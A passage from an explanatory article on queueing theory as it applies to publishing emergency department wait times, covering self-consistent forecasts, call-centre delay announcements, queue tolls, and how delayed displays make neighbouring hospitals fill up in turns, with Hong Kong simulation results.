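| 20 minutes | 4.7 and 5.3 | 35 minutes | 80 minutes | 59 minutes |
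| 30 minutes | 4.3 and 5.7 | 24 minutes | 223 minutes | 139 minutes |

Publishing a gap of zero has the same effect as publishing nothing. The published and real gaps agree at almost exactly 10 minutes, when 5.08 patients an hour go to A and 4.92 to B, and the mean waits are 55.4 and 45.4 minutes. A 10-minute gap gives odds of choosing A of 1.22 × e^(−1/6) = 1.03, which matches 5.08/4.92.

The average wait over all patients is then 50.5 minutes, compared with 74 if the town publishes nothing and 50 if patients split evenly. So an accurate forecast achieves nearly all of the possible improvement here, mainly because the two hospitals are identical and patients have only a mild preference for A.

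Near the solution, though, each extra minute in the published gap changes the real gap by about five minutes in the opposite direction. Both hospitals can keep up with their arrivals only if the published gap lies between 12 minutes in A's favour and 36 minutes in B's. The town's original forecast, with a gap of 80 minutes, was far outside that range. A forecaster who published the latest result each time would keep overshooting, so they would have to approach the solution in smaller steps.

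### What call centres add

Most of the theory of announced waits comes from call centres, where callers can't see the queue and may hang up. Armony, Shimkin and Whitt (2009), in *The Impact of Delay Announcements in Many-Server Queues with Abandonment*, asked when an announced wait would match the wait callers then experienced. In their main example, 100 agents receive calls at 1.4 times the rate they can handle, and the queue stays finite only because some callers hang up.

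If time is measured in average call lengths, the share of callers still on the line after waiting time t without an announcement is e^−t. The queue settles at the wait w at which just enough callers remain to keep the agents busy, so 1.4 × e^−w = 1 and w = 0.336. If calls last ten minutes on average, the wait is about 3.4 minutes.

Now the centre announces w to each new caller. A share e^−w stays on the line, and those who stay give up half as fast as before. The condition becomes 1.4 × e^−w × e^(−w/2) = 1, which gives w = 0.224, or about 2.2 minutes. The real wait matches the announced one and is a third shorter than before. The agents are as busy as before, so the centre serves as many callers.

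An announcement of the old 3.4-minute wait would have been wrong, because so many callers would hang up immediately that the rest would have no wait, according to the same equations. If the centre then announced a wait of zero, nobody would hang up at first and the wait would grow to 6.7 minutes.

These equations treat callers as a smooth flow. When Armony and colleagues simulated individual callers, they got almost the same average wait, 0.226, as long as callers did not become less patient after the announced time had passed. If callers then gave up eight times as fast, the self-consistent wait fell to between 0.155 and 0.169, and the equations overestimated it by about a third. A self-consistent forecast therefore depends on how people react to late service as well as to the announcement. *Call Centers with Delay Information*, by Jouini, Aksin and Dallery, also includes callers who hang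 up when they have to wait longer than announced.

A forecast can be self-consistent on average and still miss most individual waits. In the simulation with unchanged patience, a fixed announcement of 0.224 was right on average but typically differed from a caller's real wait by 0.108, about half the announced wait. Announcing the wait of the last caller to reach an agent halved that error. Armony and Maglaras, who studied centres that offer to ring callers back, proposed a live estimate that becomes exact as the number of agents grows, but an ED with four doctors on duty is far from that limit.

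Under the same theory, several forecasts can be self-consistent at once. If the announced wait is long, impatient callers hang up immediately, and those who stay tend to be patient and give up slowly, which keeps the queue long. A short announcement keeps impatient callers on the line, where they soon give up, which keeps the queue short. Armony and colleagues built an example with three self-consistent announcements, at 0.067, 0.193 and 0.224. They chose it for easy arithmetic, not realism. Still, a manager in that position could announce the shortest wait and be telling the truth.

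In *Impact of Delay Announcements in Call Centers* (Aksin, Ata and colleagues, 2017), whether a forecast comes true depends on what callers believe. Each caller decides when to give up by weighing the value of reaching an agent against the burden of each further minute. In equilibrium, the wait callers expect matches the wait they get, which economists call rational expectations. The researchers estimated the value and the burden from records of real callers' decisions, then simulated other announcements. Callers gave up earlier after hearing longer wait estimates, and less patient callers reacted more.

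If the posted wait is always 30 minutes too short and patients have learned to add 30 minutes, their beliefs are correct even though the display is wrong. But patients need practice to learn this, and most patients in the Hong Kong data visited an emergency department only once in the year.

### Why the true forecast may not be the best one

In the town, the average wait is lowest when patients split evenly between the two hospitals. To get that split, the town would have to publish a 12-minute gap between the hospitals' waits, and both waits would then be 50 minutes. The forecast that gives the lowest average wait is therefore wrong by 12 minutes, though it saves patients only half a minute on average.

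Publishing an accurate forecast instead of an exaggerated one adds more to the average wait when few patients look. Suppose 3.1% use the website and each extra hour of published wait divides their odds of choosing a hospital by 6, as in Hong Kong. The self-consistent forecast is then 88 minutes for A and 33 for B, and the average wait over all patients is 63 minutes. Publishing the old records, 110 and 30, would reduce the average to 61, because they overstate the gap and so send slightly more people to B.

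Even with perfect information, patients' choices don't minimize total waiting, because each patient considers only their own wait, not the delay they cause others. Hassin and Haviv give that delay as λW′(λ), the arrival rate times the rate at which the wait rises with arrivals. For the single-server formula, it equals λ/(μ−λ)². Before publication, hospital A has 5.5 arrivals an hour and spare capacity for 0.5 more, so one more patient adds 5.5/0.5² = 22 hours to other patients' combined waits. At B the figure is 2 hours. Someone who moves from A to B saves themselves 80 minutes and other patients about 20 hours, but the website shows only the 80 minutes.

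Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, modeled customers who see a queue and decide whether to join it. Every customer values the service at R and loses C for each unit of time spent in the system. Someone who finds i people there expects to stay for i+1 service times, each averaging 1/μ, where μ is the service rate, and so joins if R is at least (i+1)C/μ. Customers therefore keep joining until the number present reaches Rμ/C, rounded down.

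If a visit is worth 100 minutes of a patient's time and each treatment takes 10 minutes, patients join until ten are present. The best limit for everyone together is lower and depends on how many people want to come. Naor's formula gives a limit of four when six people want to come each hour, which is as many as the doctor can treat. The limit rises to five if three want to come and falls to two if twelve do. A patient who finds six people ahead expects to spend 70 minutes and gains 30, but adds more than 30 minutes in total to the waits of the people behind. Naor's remedy is a toll, and for a limit of four, a toll worth between 50 and 60 minutes of waiting stops the fifth person from joining. Emergency department fees like the one Hong Kong raised in January 2026 act as such tolls, whatever their purpose. Naor also warned that an agency trying to maximise its revenue would set the toll too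 high.

### Visible and hidden queues

A published wait makes a hidden queue partly visible, so it helps to compare hidden and visible queues. Hassin and Haviv describe the hidden version of the same model, in which patients know only the average wait and keep coming until it cancels out the value of the visit. In the example, this happens at 5.4 patients an hour, when the average time in the department reaches 100 minutes. In the table, six people an hour consider coming, and their combined benefit is given in minutes of waiting, after subtracting the time they spend in the department.

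| What people know | Who decides | Patients treated per hour | Net benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait only | Each for themselves | 5.4 | 0 minutes |
| Length of the queue | Each for themselves | 5.5 | 245 minutes |
| Average wait only | A planner who sets the share who come | 4.1 | 281 minutes |
| Length of the queue | A planner who sets the limit | 4.8 | 360 minutes |

Showing the queue makes people much better off here because they come when it is short and stay away when it is long, but they still get only about two-thirds of the possible benefit. The zero in the first row depends on everyone valuing the visit equally. If some people valued it more, they would still gain.

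Whoever runs the queue may prefer to hide it. Hassin (1986), in *Consumer Information in Markets with Random Product Quality*, studied a server who sets a price to maximise revenue and can conceal the queue. When demand is low, the server earns more by hiding the queue, because the average wait is short enough that nearly everyone joins, whereas some would leave if they saw a long queue. When demand is high, the server earns more by showing it, because customers then join when they see that the queue is short. At some intermediate levels of demand, the server hides the queue even though showing it would leave customers and server better off overall. Forcing a server to show its queue therefore helps only in some cases, but forcing it to hide a queue it would rather show never helps.

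A public ED doesn't set a price to maximise revenue, but part of the logic still applies. Hassin and Roet-Green study queues that are costly for customers to inspect, and use emergency rooms as an example of a service whose fee is fixed from outside. They note that a visible queue can attract either more or fewer customers than a hidden one. A hospital that publishes its waits to reduce attendance could therefore increase it.

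Information can also make customers worse off on average, even when nobody hides anything. *Analysis and Comparison of Queues with Different Levels of Delay Information* (Guo, 2007), a doctoral dissertation that includes a model developed with Guo's supervisor, Paul Zipkin, compares customers who know nothing about the queue, customers who know its length, and customers who know their exact wait. In one example, half the customers mind waiting very little. The other half mind it a great deal, and the service is barely worth having for them even with no wait. Without information, only the patient half come, and their average benefit is 0.75 on a scale where the service itself is worth 1. When everyone can see the queue, some of the impatient half also come when it is empty. The impatient half gain only about 0.005 each on average, while the average benefit to the patient half falls to 0.71.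 The average over everyone falls from 0.375 to 0.358.

At a hospital, the impatient half might be people with complaints so minor that they would come only if the waiting room were empty. Hassin and Haviv compare such cases to the Braess paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

Guo also found that more information brings in more customers if they differ enough in how much they mind waiting, but can drive them away if they are too alike. Whether customers benefit depends on how many of them are barely interested in the service. In Guo's numerical tests, information hurt customers only when most were barely interested and demand was high. Guo calls the effects small, which is fair in absolute terms, but in the worst case listed, where demand was four times capacity, knowing the queue length cut the average benefit by about 30%.

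*Optimal Provision-After-Wait in Healthcare* (Braverman, Chen and Kannan, 2013) models patients who need planned treatment, know every hospital's wait and choose freely among hospitals. The waits adjust until demand fits each hospital's quota. In the model, they always converge to a single best equilibrium, so a forecast of those equilibrium waits would still come true when patients acted on it.

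But the time patients spend queueing for the hospital they prefer benefits nobody. Suppose everyone in a town prefers one hospital, which has room for only half of them, and the extra time they would wait for it is spread evenly between 0 and 60 minutes. Its extra wait grows to 30 minutes. The patients who go there value it at 45 minutes on average, so their net gain is 15 minutes. If the town drew lots instead, the winners would gain 30 minutes on average without the extra wait, and the total benefit would double. Braverman and colleagues proved that, with two hospitals, a lottery does better than free choice unless some patients have exceptionally strong preferences. Few people would accept a lottery for emergency care, but the result shows how much of a popular hospital's advantage its own queue can cancel out.

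### Forecasts that patients have reason to believe

If a slightly false forecast gives a better result than a true one, hospitals have a motive to publish the false one, and patients have reason to distrust hospital forecasts. Allon, Bassamboo and Gurvich (2011), in *We Will Be Right with You*, analysed this as cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener cannot check.

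Suppose the wait is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 180 minutes, and patients come only if they expect less than 60. A hospital that wants every patient it can get would always report a quiet department. Patients would know this, ignore the message and assume the average, 90 minutes, so nobody would come. Now suppose the hospital prefers patients to go elsewhere once the wait passes 90 minutes, because crowding causes it problems too. It can then announce "quiet" below 90 minutes and "busy" above, and it has no reason to lie. Patients who hear "quiet" expect 45 minutes and come.

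The hospital could not credibly publish exact minutes here, because when the wait was 75 minutes it would be tempted to publish 50. The vague message works because the hospital and its patients agree about the extremes. The hospital gains because the message also draws in patients who would have stayed away had they known the wait was 75 minutes. Allon and colleagues found that the credible message might be as crude as "high congestion" or "low congestion", or as detailed as the full state of the queue. *The Impact of Delaying the Delay Announcement* (Allon and Bassamboo, 2012), which used a later model, found that holding an announcement back can make it more credible in some settings and less credible in others. Whenever the delay created credibility, both the firm and its customers gained.

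Patients who come to a hospital find out how long they waited, so its published figures are not entirely cheap talk. But they may not find out which waits went into the average or what counted as the end of a wait, and emergency physicians complained in 2012 about differences in both. Hong Kong's light-bulb warning is a vague message in Allon and colleagues' sense, and a public authority that gains little from an extra patient has little reason to misuse it. A hospital that earns money from each visit and advertises short waits has more reason to misuse such a message.

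### What changes in an emergency department

These models mostly leave out triage, which gives each urgency category its own wait, so a self-consistent forecast would need one wait per category per hospital. Each wait depends on arrivals in its own category and in the more urgent ones, so the short argument for a single solution no longer works. Triage also changes which patients an extra arrival delays, since a patient with a heart attack delays nearly everyone, including people who came earlier.

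Arrivals also change by the hour, whereas the models describe queues with a steady average. An ED may be filling up at 6 p.m. and emptying at 3 a.m., so the forecast has to cover each hour of the day. It is self-consistent only if it stays correct after some patients move their visits to a later hour in response.

In Naor's model, customers know what the service is worth to them and lose nothing by leaving. Naor called the assumption that all customers have equal rewards and costs a gross simplification. In an ED, people must guess how ill they are, and for a few of them leaving is dangerous. Naor's conclusion that too many people join does not apply there, because the people who leave may be the ones who need care. A published wait of five hours can be correct for the average patient and badly misleading for someone with chest pain, whom a doctor would see within minutes. Hong Kong reduces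 this problem by publishing separate times for each category, but patients still have to guess which category a nurse would put them in.

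## Why can publishing waits make hospitals fill up in turns?

A self-consistent forecast describes the queue that patients will meet when they arrive. Most hospitals publish older information, such as the average wait over the last few hours, and patients then need time to travel. If many patients react to these old figures, they arrive together at the hospital that was quiet and make it busy, while the display still shows it as quiet. Once the display updates, the crowd moves to the other hospital. This crowding is called herding, and the back-and-forth it causes is called oscillation.

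Suppose the town with two hospitals updates its display only every three hours, everyone reads the figures, and patients choose by the same rule as before. The results below come from counting patients in and out, at ten minutes of work each.

| Hour | Wait at A | Wait at B | Arrivals per hour at A and B until the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 minutes | 30 minutes | 2.4 and 7.6 |
| 3 | 3 minutes | 77 minutes | 8.1 and 1.9 |
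| 6 | 65 minutes | 0 minutes | 2.9 and 7.1 |
| 9 | 0 minutes | 32 minutes | |

Every figure is correct when the town publishes it, but each time too many patients respond by going to the quieter hospital. B's queue empties shortly before hour 5, and over the next hour its doctors treat only about two patients, although they could treat six. Meanwhile, A's queue grows to six or seven people. If patients had kept the two queues level, both hospitals would have stayed busy and only two people would be waiting across the town.

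The swings in the table shrink because the town can treat two more patients an hour than it receives and the count leaves out random variation. Whether swings die out or continue indefinitely depends mainly on how delayed the information is and how strongly patients react to it.

### A model of two queues and old information

Pender, Rand and Wesson (2018), in *Managing Information in Queues*, worked out how out of date queue information can be before two queues start to grow and shrink in turn. In their model, λ patients an hour choose between hospitals A and B after reading how many people were at each one Δ hours ago. Treatment starts on arrival and lasts 1/μ hours on average, so patients leave each hospital at a rate of μ times the number present. This is a fluid model, which treats patients as a continuous flow, so a hospital can have 5.3 people in it.

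Patients choose by a logit rule, like the one in the town example. Each extra person on display at A divides the odds of choosing A by e^θ, where θ is the patients' sensitivity. If q_A and q_B are the numbers present, then

dq_A/dt = λ · e^(−θq_A(t−Δ)) / [e^(−θq_A(t−Δ)) + e^(−θq_B(t−Δ))] − μq_A(t),

and the equation for B is the same with the letters swapped. Pender and colleagues set θ to 1. The version with a general θ appears in later papers, such as the one by Doldo, Pender and Rand (2020), in *Breaking the Symmetry in Queues with Delayed Information*.

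The two hospitals are in balance when each has λ/(2μ) people. The delay makes no difference there, because the old and current figures are the same, but it starts to matter after a small disturbance.

### The critical delay

Let v be the difference between the two hospitals, q_A − q_B. If patients see a small difference v, the share who choose A is about ½ − θv/4 and the share who choose B is about ½ + θv/4. Subtracting B's equation from A's gives

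dv/dt = −(λθ/2) · v(t−Δ) − μ · v(t).

The second term always shrinks the difference, because the fuller hospital discharges more patients. The first term is the patients' reaction, which counteracts the difference they saw on the display. This also shrinks the actual difference if there is no delay. But with a delay, patients may still be avoiding A after it has become the emptier hospital, and their reaction then makes the difference larger.

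The critical delay is the one at which a swing neither fades nor grows. To find it, put a steady swing, v = cos(ωt), into the equation. The cosine terms and the sine terms must balance separately, which gives

cos(ωΔ) = −2μ/(λθ) and sin(ωΔ) = 2ω/(λθ).

The squares of a cosine and a sine of the same angle add up to 1, so ω = ½√(λ²θ² − 4μ²). The first condition says that ωΔ = arccos(−2μ/(λθ)), and dividing by ω gives

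Δ = 2 · arccos(−2μ/(λθ)) / √(λ²θ² − 4μ²).

This matches the published formula, which Pender and colleagues derived using complex exponentials. They used the same method to show that the swings fade if the delay is shorter than the critical value and grow if it is longer. The swings stop growing once the difference on display is so large that patients can hardly react more strongly, and then they repeat. Lengthening the delay further never brings the balance back.

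The formula applies only if λθ is greater than 2μ. Otherwise, discharges shrink the difference between the hospitals faster than patients' reactions can enlarge it, and the hospitals stop filling up in turns, however old the published figures are.

With 10 patients arriving an hour, a sensitivity of 1 and an average stay of one hour (λ = 10, θ = 1 and μ = 1), ω = ½√96 = 4.90 and arccos(−0.2) = 1.77, so the critical delay is 1.77/4.90 = 0.362 hours, or 22 minutes. A full swing takes 77 minutes, so the busier hospital changes about every 38 minutes. Pender and colleagues simulated this case and found that the queues levelled out with a delay of 0.34 hours but kept swinging with a delay of 0.4 hours. Their text misplaces the decimal point in the critical value, giving 0.03614, but Doldo and colleagues print 0.3617.

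For a given μ, the critical delay depends only on λθ, so doubling the number of patients has the same effect as doubling their sensitivity. The results below assume an average stay of one hour.

| λθ | Critical delay |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | None (always stable) |
| 3 | 123 minutes |
| 5 | 52 minutes |
| 10 | 22 minutes |
| 20 | 10 minutes |

The swings are small when the delay is just past the critical delay, and they grow with the square root of the amount by which the delay exceeds it. In an example by Doldo and colleagues with about five people at each hospital, the gap between the lowest and highest number present was 1.4 when the delay was 3 minutes past critical and 2.8 when it was 12 minutes past.

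### What a rolling average does

Pender and colleagues also modelled patients who see the average queue over the last Δ hours. Averaging affects stability because it makes the information older and flattens swings. The average moment in a four-hour window was two hours ago, and a swing shorter than the window partly cancels itself out.

The flattening lets the queues settle even when the figures are much older. With λ = 10, θ = 1 and μ = 1, the formula gives a critical window of about 2.1 hours, so the queues can settle with figures that are on average more than an hour old. When patients see a single past value, the queues settle only if that value is less than 22 minutes old. The simulations were consistent with the formula, as the queues settled with a two-hour window and swung with a four-hour one.

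Less expectedly, the critical window does not simply get shorter as hospitals get busier. Solving the equations for several arrival rates shows why.

| Patients per hour (θ = 1, μ = 1) | Windows that cause lasting swings |
|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | None |
| 10 | 2.1 to 6.0 hours |
| 10.5 | 1.9 to 6.8 hours |
| 20 | 0.6 to 18 hours |

For each arrival rate above about 9.2, hospitals fill up in turns only when the averaging window lies between a lower and an upper limit. Below the lower limit, the figures are fresh enough to prevent the swings. Above the upper limit, the average barely moves during a swing, so patients have little to react to. As arrivals increase, the lower limit falls and the upper limit rises. At 10 patients an hour, the limits lie on either side of a four-hour window. *An Asymptotic Analysis of Queues with Delayed Information*, a companion paper by Pender, Rand and Wesson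 (2018), gives the formula for this dividing line, (λ − 2μ)/(2μ²).

In one published example, Pender and colleagues describe a window of 0.1 hours as unstable when λ = 100, but the limit from their own equation is 0.103, so the tiny swings they plotted should die out slowly.

A very long window is a poor remedy anyway, because the display would hardly change. It could not cause swings, but patients also could not use it to see which hospital is emptier tonight.

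### Publishing how fast the queue is growing

A hospital could instead tell patients which way its queue is moving. Novitzky and colleagues studied a display that shows the queue length plus δ times its rate of change. If δ were 0.1 hours, a queue of 8 patients growing by 5 an hour would appear as 8.5. The display is therefore a short forecast of roughly how long the queue will be δ hours later.

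For two hospitals, the critical delay becomes

Δ = arccos(−(δλ²θ² + 4μ) / (2λθ(1 + δμ))) · √((4 − δ²λ²θ²) / (λ²θ² − 4μ²)).

With the same values as before, the best δ is about 0.08 hours, or 5 minutes, which raises the critical delay only slightly, from 21.7 minutes to 24.2. When δ is above about 8 minutes, the hospitals are less stable than with the plain queue length, and at 12 minutes their queues swing however short the delay is.

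The 12-minute limit follows from the size of the reaction. If A's queue starts to grow faster than B's by one patient an hour, the display counts this as δ extra patients at A, and the reaction changes the difference in growth by δλθ/2 patients an hour in the other direction. If δλθ/2 is more than 1, each reaction is larger than the change that caused it, and the queues can never settle. Setting δ equal to the full delay, to cancel it, would therefore make things much worse here.

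If the delay is too long for any δ to stop the swings, using the rate of change can still make them smaller. With a half-hour delay, Novitzky and colleagues found that the swings were smallest at a δ of about 0.11 hours, somewhat more than the value that postpones swings longest.

The remedy is probably weaker at a real hospital than in the model, where the rate of change is known exactly. A department that expects 5 arrivals in an hour will often get 3 or 7 by chance. An estimate of how fast its queue is growing would therefore be mostly noise, and that noise would affect the waiting times patients see.

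Researchers have also studied this problem for a dispatcher who sends every customer to a queue. *Randomized Routing to Remote Queues* (2025) describes *load balancing* with delayed information as still an open problem in 2019, and discusses two approaches. One estimates the queue that will have formed by keeping track of customers already sent. The other chooses at random, with only a slightly higher chance for the shortest queue. An ambulance control room could do either. A public website does not know who is on the way, but low take-up has much the same effect as the second approach, because most patients ignore the figures and only a few extra go to the quieter hospital.

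### Unequal hospitals and changing arrivals

Real hospitals are not identical, so Doldo and colleagues changed one hospital slightly and recalculated the critical delay, which was 21.7 minutes for identical hospitals. It rose to 21.9 minutes when one hospital treated patients 10% faster. It fell to 20.4 minutes when patients were 10% more sensitive to one hospital's queue, and to 21.6 minutes when one hospital's arrival rate was 1% higher.

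A mild preference for one hospital made almost no difference, but a strong one should help keep the hospitals from filling up in turns. If a share p of patients choose A when the hospitals are in balance, the same derivation gives 2p(1−p)λθ in place of λθ/2. This term is largest when p is one half. If 80% of patients choose A out of habit, the critical delay in the example rises to 37 minutes. People with strong habits need a larger difference in waits before they switch, so fewer of them switch at once.

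Arrivals also vary with the time of day. In the companion paper, Pender and colleagues let the arrival rate rise and fall by 20%. They found that, to a first approximation, this variation affects the critical delay only if its frequency is exactly twice that of the queues' swings. In the example, arrivals would have to peak every 38 minutes, and the critical delay would then fall from 21.7 minutes to 20.5. The daily cycle in ED arrivals is far slower.

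The result covers only small variations, though, and EDs are much busier in the early evening than at 4 a.m. When arrivals change slowly, it is reasonable to apply the formula hour by hour. According to the table of critical delays, a display with a one-hour information delay would be harmless when λθ is 3 but cause swings when λθ is 10. The same website could therefore be stable at night and unstable during the evening rush, when patients would most like to use it.

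### Where the delay comes from

Four things make a published wait old by the time a patient acts on it.

The largest source of delay is usually the averaging window. HCA's Florida hospitals publish the average wait over the past four hours, and Niagara uses the past six. Healthcare Dive reported that another Florida hospital used the previous 60 minutes. On average, the waits in a window ended half a window ago, which is two hours for a four-hour window.

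A patient's recorded wait also reflects the line when the patient joined it, not when the doctor saw them. If waits are an hour long, a rolling average of waits reflects conditions an hour earlier than a rolling average of the number of people waiting. Pender and colleagues model the number of people, so their results are slightly optimistic for the displays hospitals use.

On average, the update interval adds half its length to the delay, plus any time the software takes to process the data. Scottsdale Healthcare in Arizona updated its figures every three minutes, according to KevinMD (2011), a physicians' blog, while HCA's hospitals in Florida update theirs every 30. Pender and colleagues found a processing lag at JFK Medical Center in Florida, whose page at 4:04 p.m. showed a 12-minute wait as of 3:44 p.m. In their example with single past values, those 20 minutes would nearly equal the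 critical delay, even before counting patients' travel time.

The last source of delay is the journey. Medical Xpress (2010) described four medical centres run by Akron General in Ohio, about half an hour apart. One afternoon the main site posted a wait of 53 minutes and the suburban sites posted less than 20, so a patient who drove from the main site to a suburban one would have saved very little time, even if the waits had not changed on the way. Better software can remove the other sources of delay, but the only way to allow for the journey is to forecast the wait at the time of arrival.

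Columbia Business School, in a summary of research by Dong and colleagues, warns that posting waits can backfire if hospitals don't constantly update them. But constant updates don't remove the delay from averaging, because a four-hour average is still about two hours old even if it is updated every minute.

### Would real emergency departments swing?

The model assumes that every patient reads the display, that a doctor sees each patient immediately, and that the information delay is the same for everyone. All three assumptions are false for EDs, and they bias its results in different directions.

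Take-up, the share f of patients who use the figures, matters most. With take-up f, λ in the patients' reaction becomes fλ. In the example with a critical delay of 22 minutes, no delay would cause lasting swings unless at least 20% of patients used the display, far above the 2–3% that researchers estimated in Ontario and Hong Kong.

The assumption of unlimited doctors makes the model too stable. Doldo and colleagues defend it as a manager's best case, and note that a model with limited servers reduces to the same equations with different parameters. But when both hospitals have a line, the fuller one does not discharge patients faster, so the term with μ disappears from the equation for the difference between the hospitals. The critical delay is then π/(fλθ), and no level of λθ keeps the hospitals safe whatever the delay.

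In Hong Kong, each extra hour of displayed wait divided a semi-urgent user's odds of choosing a hospital by about 6. In the town, each extra person in line adds ten minutes to the wait, so θ = 0.30. With λ = 10, the formula gives a critical delay of 63 minutes if everyone uses the figures and about 34 hours if 3.1% do.

The same steps work for a rolling average with window W. If the figures are on average a hours old when the patient arrives, swings last when take-up exceeds

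f = (2ω/(λθ)) · (ωW/2) / sin(ωW/2), with ω = π/(2a).

The table below uses the town's hospitals, waits of an hour and a journey of half an hour.

| Display | Average age on arrival | Take-up needed for lasting swings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people now waiting | 30 minutes | Impossible (over 100%) |
| One-hour average, updated continuously | 2 hours | 54% |
| Four-hour average, updated every 30 minutes | 3 hours 45 minutes | 32% |
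| Six-hour average, updated every 5 minutes | 4 hours 33 minutes | 28% |

Differences in patients' travel times reduce the swings a little. If travel times are spread evenly between zero and an hour, they affect the equation in the same way as a one-hour average, which flattens swings. The result also depends on the rule patients use to choose a hospital. *Queues with Delayed Information* (2022) studies how the critical delay changes under rules other than the logit, but nobody knows exactly which rule patients follow.

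Chance and the overnight drop in queues would also make regular swings hard to see in EDs. Pender and colleagues recommend the fluid model for places with very large crowds, such as theme parks. In their model with about five people at a hospital, random arrivals and departures alone would typically move the number by about two either way, more than the swings just past the critical delay. When both hospitals have a line, a full swing takes four times the age of the information, so a four-hour average would produce swings of about 15 hours. Many departments clear most of their queue overnight, before such a swing could finish, so a town would see one overshoot in an evening, like the first few hours of the example.

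Still, Dong and colleagues found signs of swings in US hospital networks. Their numerical experiments in *The Impact of Delay Announcements on Hospital Network Coordination and Waiting Times* suggest that displays based on historical averages could cause such swings and lengthen average waits when patients are sensitive to them. By the calculation above, roughly a third of patients would have to react to the displays, or a smaller share would have to react much more strongly than people in Hong Kong. Either is possible where hospitals advertise their waits on billboards, but the swings may also have other causes. A random surge at one hospital followed by a surge at its neighbour would look similar in the records.

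## How do accuracy, update frequency and take-up decide whether publishing helps?

Two research groups simulated the same three Hong Kong hospitals to find out when public displays shorten or lengthen waits. In both simulations, forecasts that start from the present queue shortened waits even when many patients used them. A summary of the past three hours shortened waits while few patients used it, but waits began to climb again once take-up passed roughly 20–30%. Take-up in Hong Kong is only about 3%, so this risk matters mainly to hospitals that plan to promote their displays. The 20% figure depends heavily on how the simulated patients choose a hospital.

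### Three emergency departments on one island

Zou and colleagues built their simulation from records of 317,519 visits in 2019 to the three public EDs on Hong Kong Island. The visit counts match those of Queen Mary Hospital, Pamela Youde Nethersole Eastern Hospital and Ruttonjee Hospital, which Park and colleagues also simulated. Patients must cross the harbour to reach any other public ED, so few leave the island and the three EDs form a nearly closed network.

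The software creates patients at random, at rates that vary by hour and home district. About 32% come by ambulance. The others' travel times come from Google Maps, on the assumption that 90% take public transport and 10% drive. Those who use the display choose the ED with the lowest total of travel time and published wait. Each ED treats patients in order of arrival, and some patients leave before being treated.

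With no users, the simulated mean wait was 78.2 minutes, compared with 78.8 in the records, and 2.83% of patients left without being seen, compared with 2.74%. The pattern over the day also matched. This is good evidence that the simulated queues behave like real ones, but it doesn't test the choice rule, because nobody in that run looked at the display.

Zou and colleagues then tried seven ways of computing the published wait: four summaries of past waits (the rolling average, exponential smoothing, the last patient seen and the 95th percentile), linear regression, a neural network and a perfect forecast. The perfect forecast is possible only because the software has each simulated patient's treatment time in advance. They combined each method with four update intervals (continuous, 5, 15 and 30 minutes) and seven levels of take-up from 0 to 100%. Every combination ran for 5,000 simulated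 weeks after a 50-week warm-up, so chance has little influence on the results.

Take-up here is a share of walk-in patients. When it reaches 100%, about 68% of all patients are using the display.

### What an accurate forecast achieves

The table gives the main results with continuous updates.

| Published wait | Take-up | Mean wait | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 78 minutes | |
| Perfect forecast | 100% | 56 minutes | −29% |
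| Regression or neural network | 100% | At most 58 minutes | About −26% or better |
| 95th percentile of the past three hours | 10% | 71 minutes | −9% |
| 95th percentile of the past three hours | 100% | 153 minutes | +96% |

With perfect forecasts and full take-up, the standard deviation of waits also fell from 66 minutes to 38, and the share of patients who left without being seen fell from 2.8% to 1.7%. Each extra group of users brought less benefit than the one before, as we would expect if the first few people to leave a crowded ED relieve it most.

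Mean waits fell most, by 39%, at the most crowded of the three EDs. They also fell by 18% at the least crowded, even though it presumably took in patients from the other two. This is probably because patients could go to an ED with spare time when another had a line. Suppose two hospitals with one doctor each receive 5 patients an hour per hospital and can each treat 6, so that each has a mean wait of 50 minutes. If every patient could go to whichever doctor was free next, the standard formula for one line with two doctors gives a mean wait of 23 minutes. Neither hospital is busier on average, so the whole saving comes from using one doctor's spare time when the other has a line.

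Mean waits with the regression and neural network forecasts stayed within 4% of the mean wait with a perfect forecast at every level of take-up, although both models' forecasts were far from perfect. Patients use the forecasts only to compare hospitals, so a forecast that is 20 minutes too high everywhere sends nobody to the wrong one. Errors that differ between hospitals mislead patients, but a 15-minute error in the predicted difference between two hospitals can add at most 15 minutes to a patient's wait, because it changes the choice only if the true difference is smaller than that. Zou and colleagues conclude that very complex models may add little once a forecast is reasonably accurate.

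### Why summaries of past waits do worse

For all four summaries of past waits, the mean wait followed a U-shaped curve, falling as the first patients began to use the display and rising again as more did. For the 95th percentile, Zou and colleagues put the turning point at about 20% take-up.

Two imaginary hospitals show what goes wrong. At hospital A, a rush has just ended. Patients who reached a doctor at 7 p.m. had waited 150 minutes, and the wait fell to 120 minutes for those seen at 8 p.m., 70 at 9 p.m. and 40 at 10 p.m. Someone who arrives at 10 p.m. will wait 30 minutes. At hospital B, the wait has been 60 minutes all evening, so every method gives 60. If A's doctors saw patients at a steady rate, the displays at 10 p.m. would be as follows.

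| Published wait | Hospital A | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| Last patient seen | 40 minutes | 20 minutes shorter |
| Median, past hour | 55 minutes | 5 minutes shorter |
| 95th percentile, past hour | 70 minutes | 10 minutes longer |
| Mean or median, past three hours | 95 minutes | 35 minutes longer |
| 95th percentile, past three hours | 145 minutes | 85 minutes longer |
| What a newcomer will really wait | 30 minutes | 30 minutes shorter |

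When patients are seen in order of arrival, those who arrive at about the same time wait about equally long, so the 95th percentile is close to the longest wait of the past three hours. It rises almost as soon as a queue builds up, but it stays high for nearly three hours after the peak has passed. A patient who lives next door to A and 40 minutes from B would see total times of 145 minutes for A and 100 for B, travel to B, and take 70 minutes longer than if they had gone to A.

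The size of the published gap matters as well as the age of the data. Users compare the gap with their travel time, so a method that widens it makes longer journeys look worthwhile. In this example, the three-hour mean is about as old as the 95th percentile, but its false gap of 35 minutes attracts only people who live fairly near B, while the percentile's gap of 85 minutes attracts nearly everyone. In a real ED, the 95th percentile of all patients' waits widens the gap further, because it mostly reflects the least urgent patients.

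The wait of the last patient seen looks like a good forecast at 10 p.m., when the queue is short. At 7 p.m. it would have been 150 minutes, but someone who arrived then waited only about 93. This forecast is most out of date when queues are longest, which is also when patients have most reason to check it.

Regression and the neural network also make errors, but a display based on old waits shows every user the same error for hours, so they all go the same way. Zou and colleagues compare this with multiprocessor computers, where programs that choose a processor from outdated load figures can crowd onto the same processors and do worse than if they had chosen at random.

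### A method has no single accuracy

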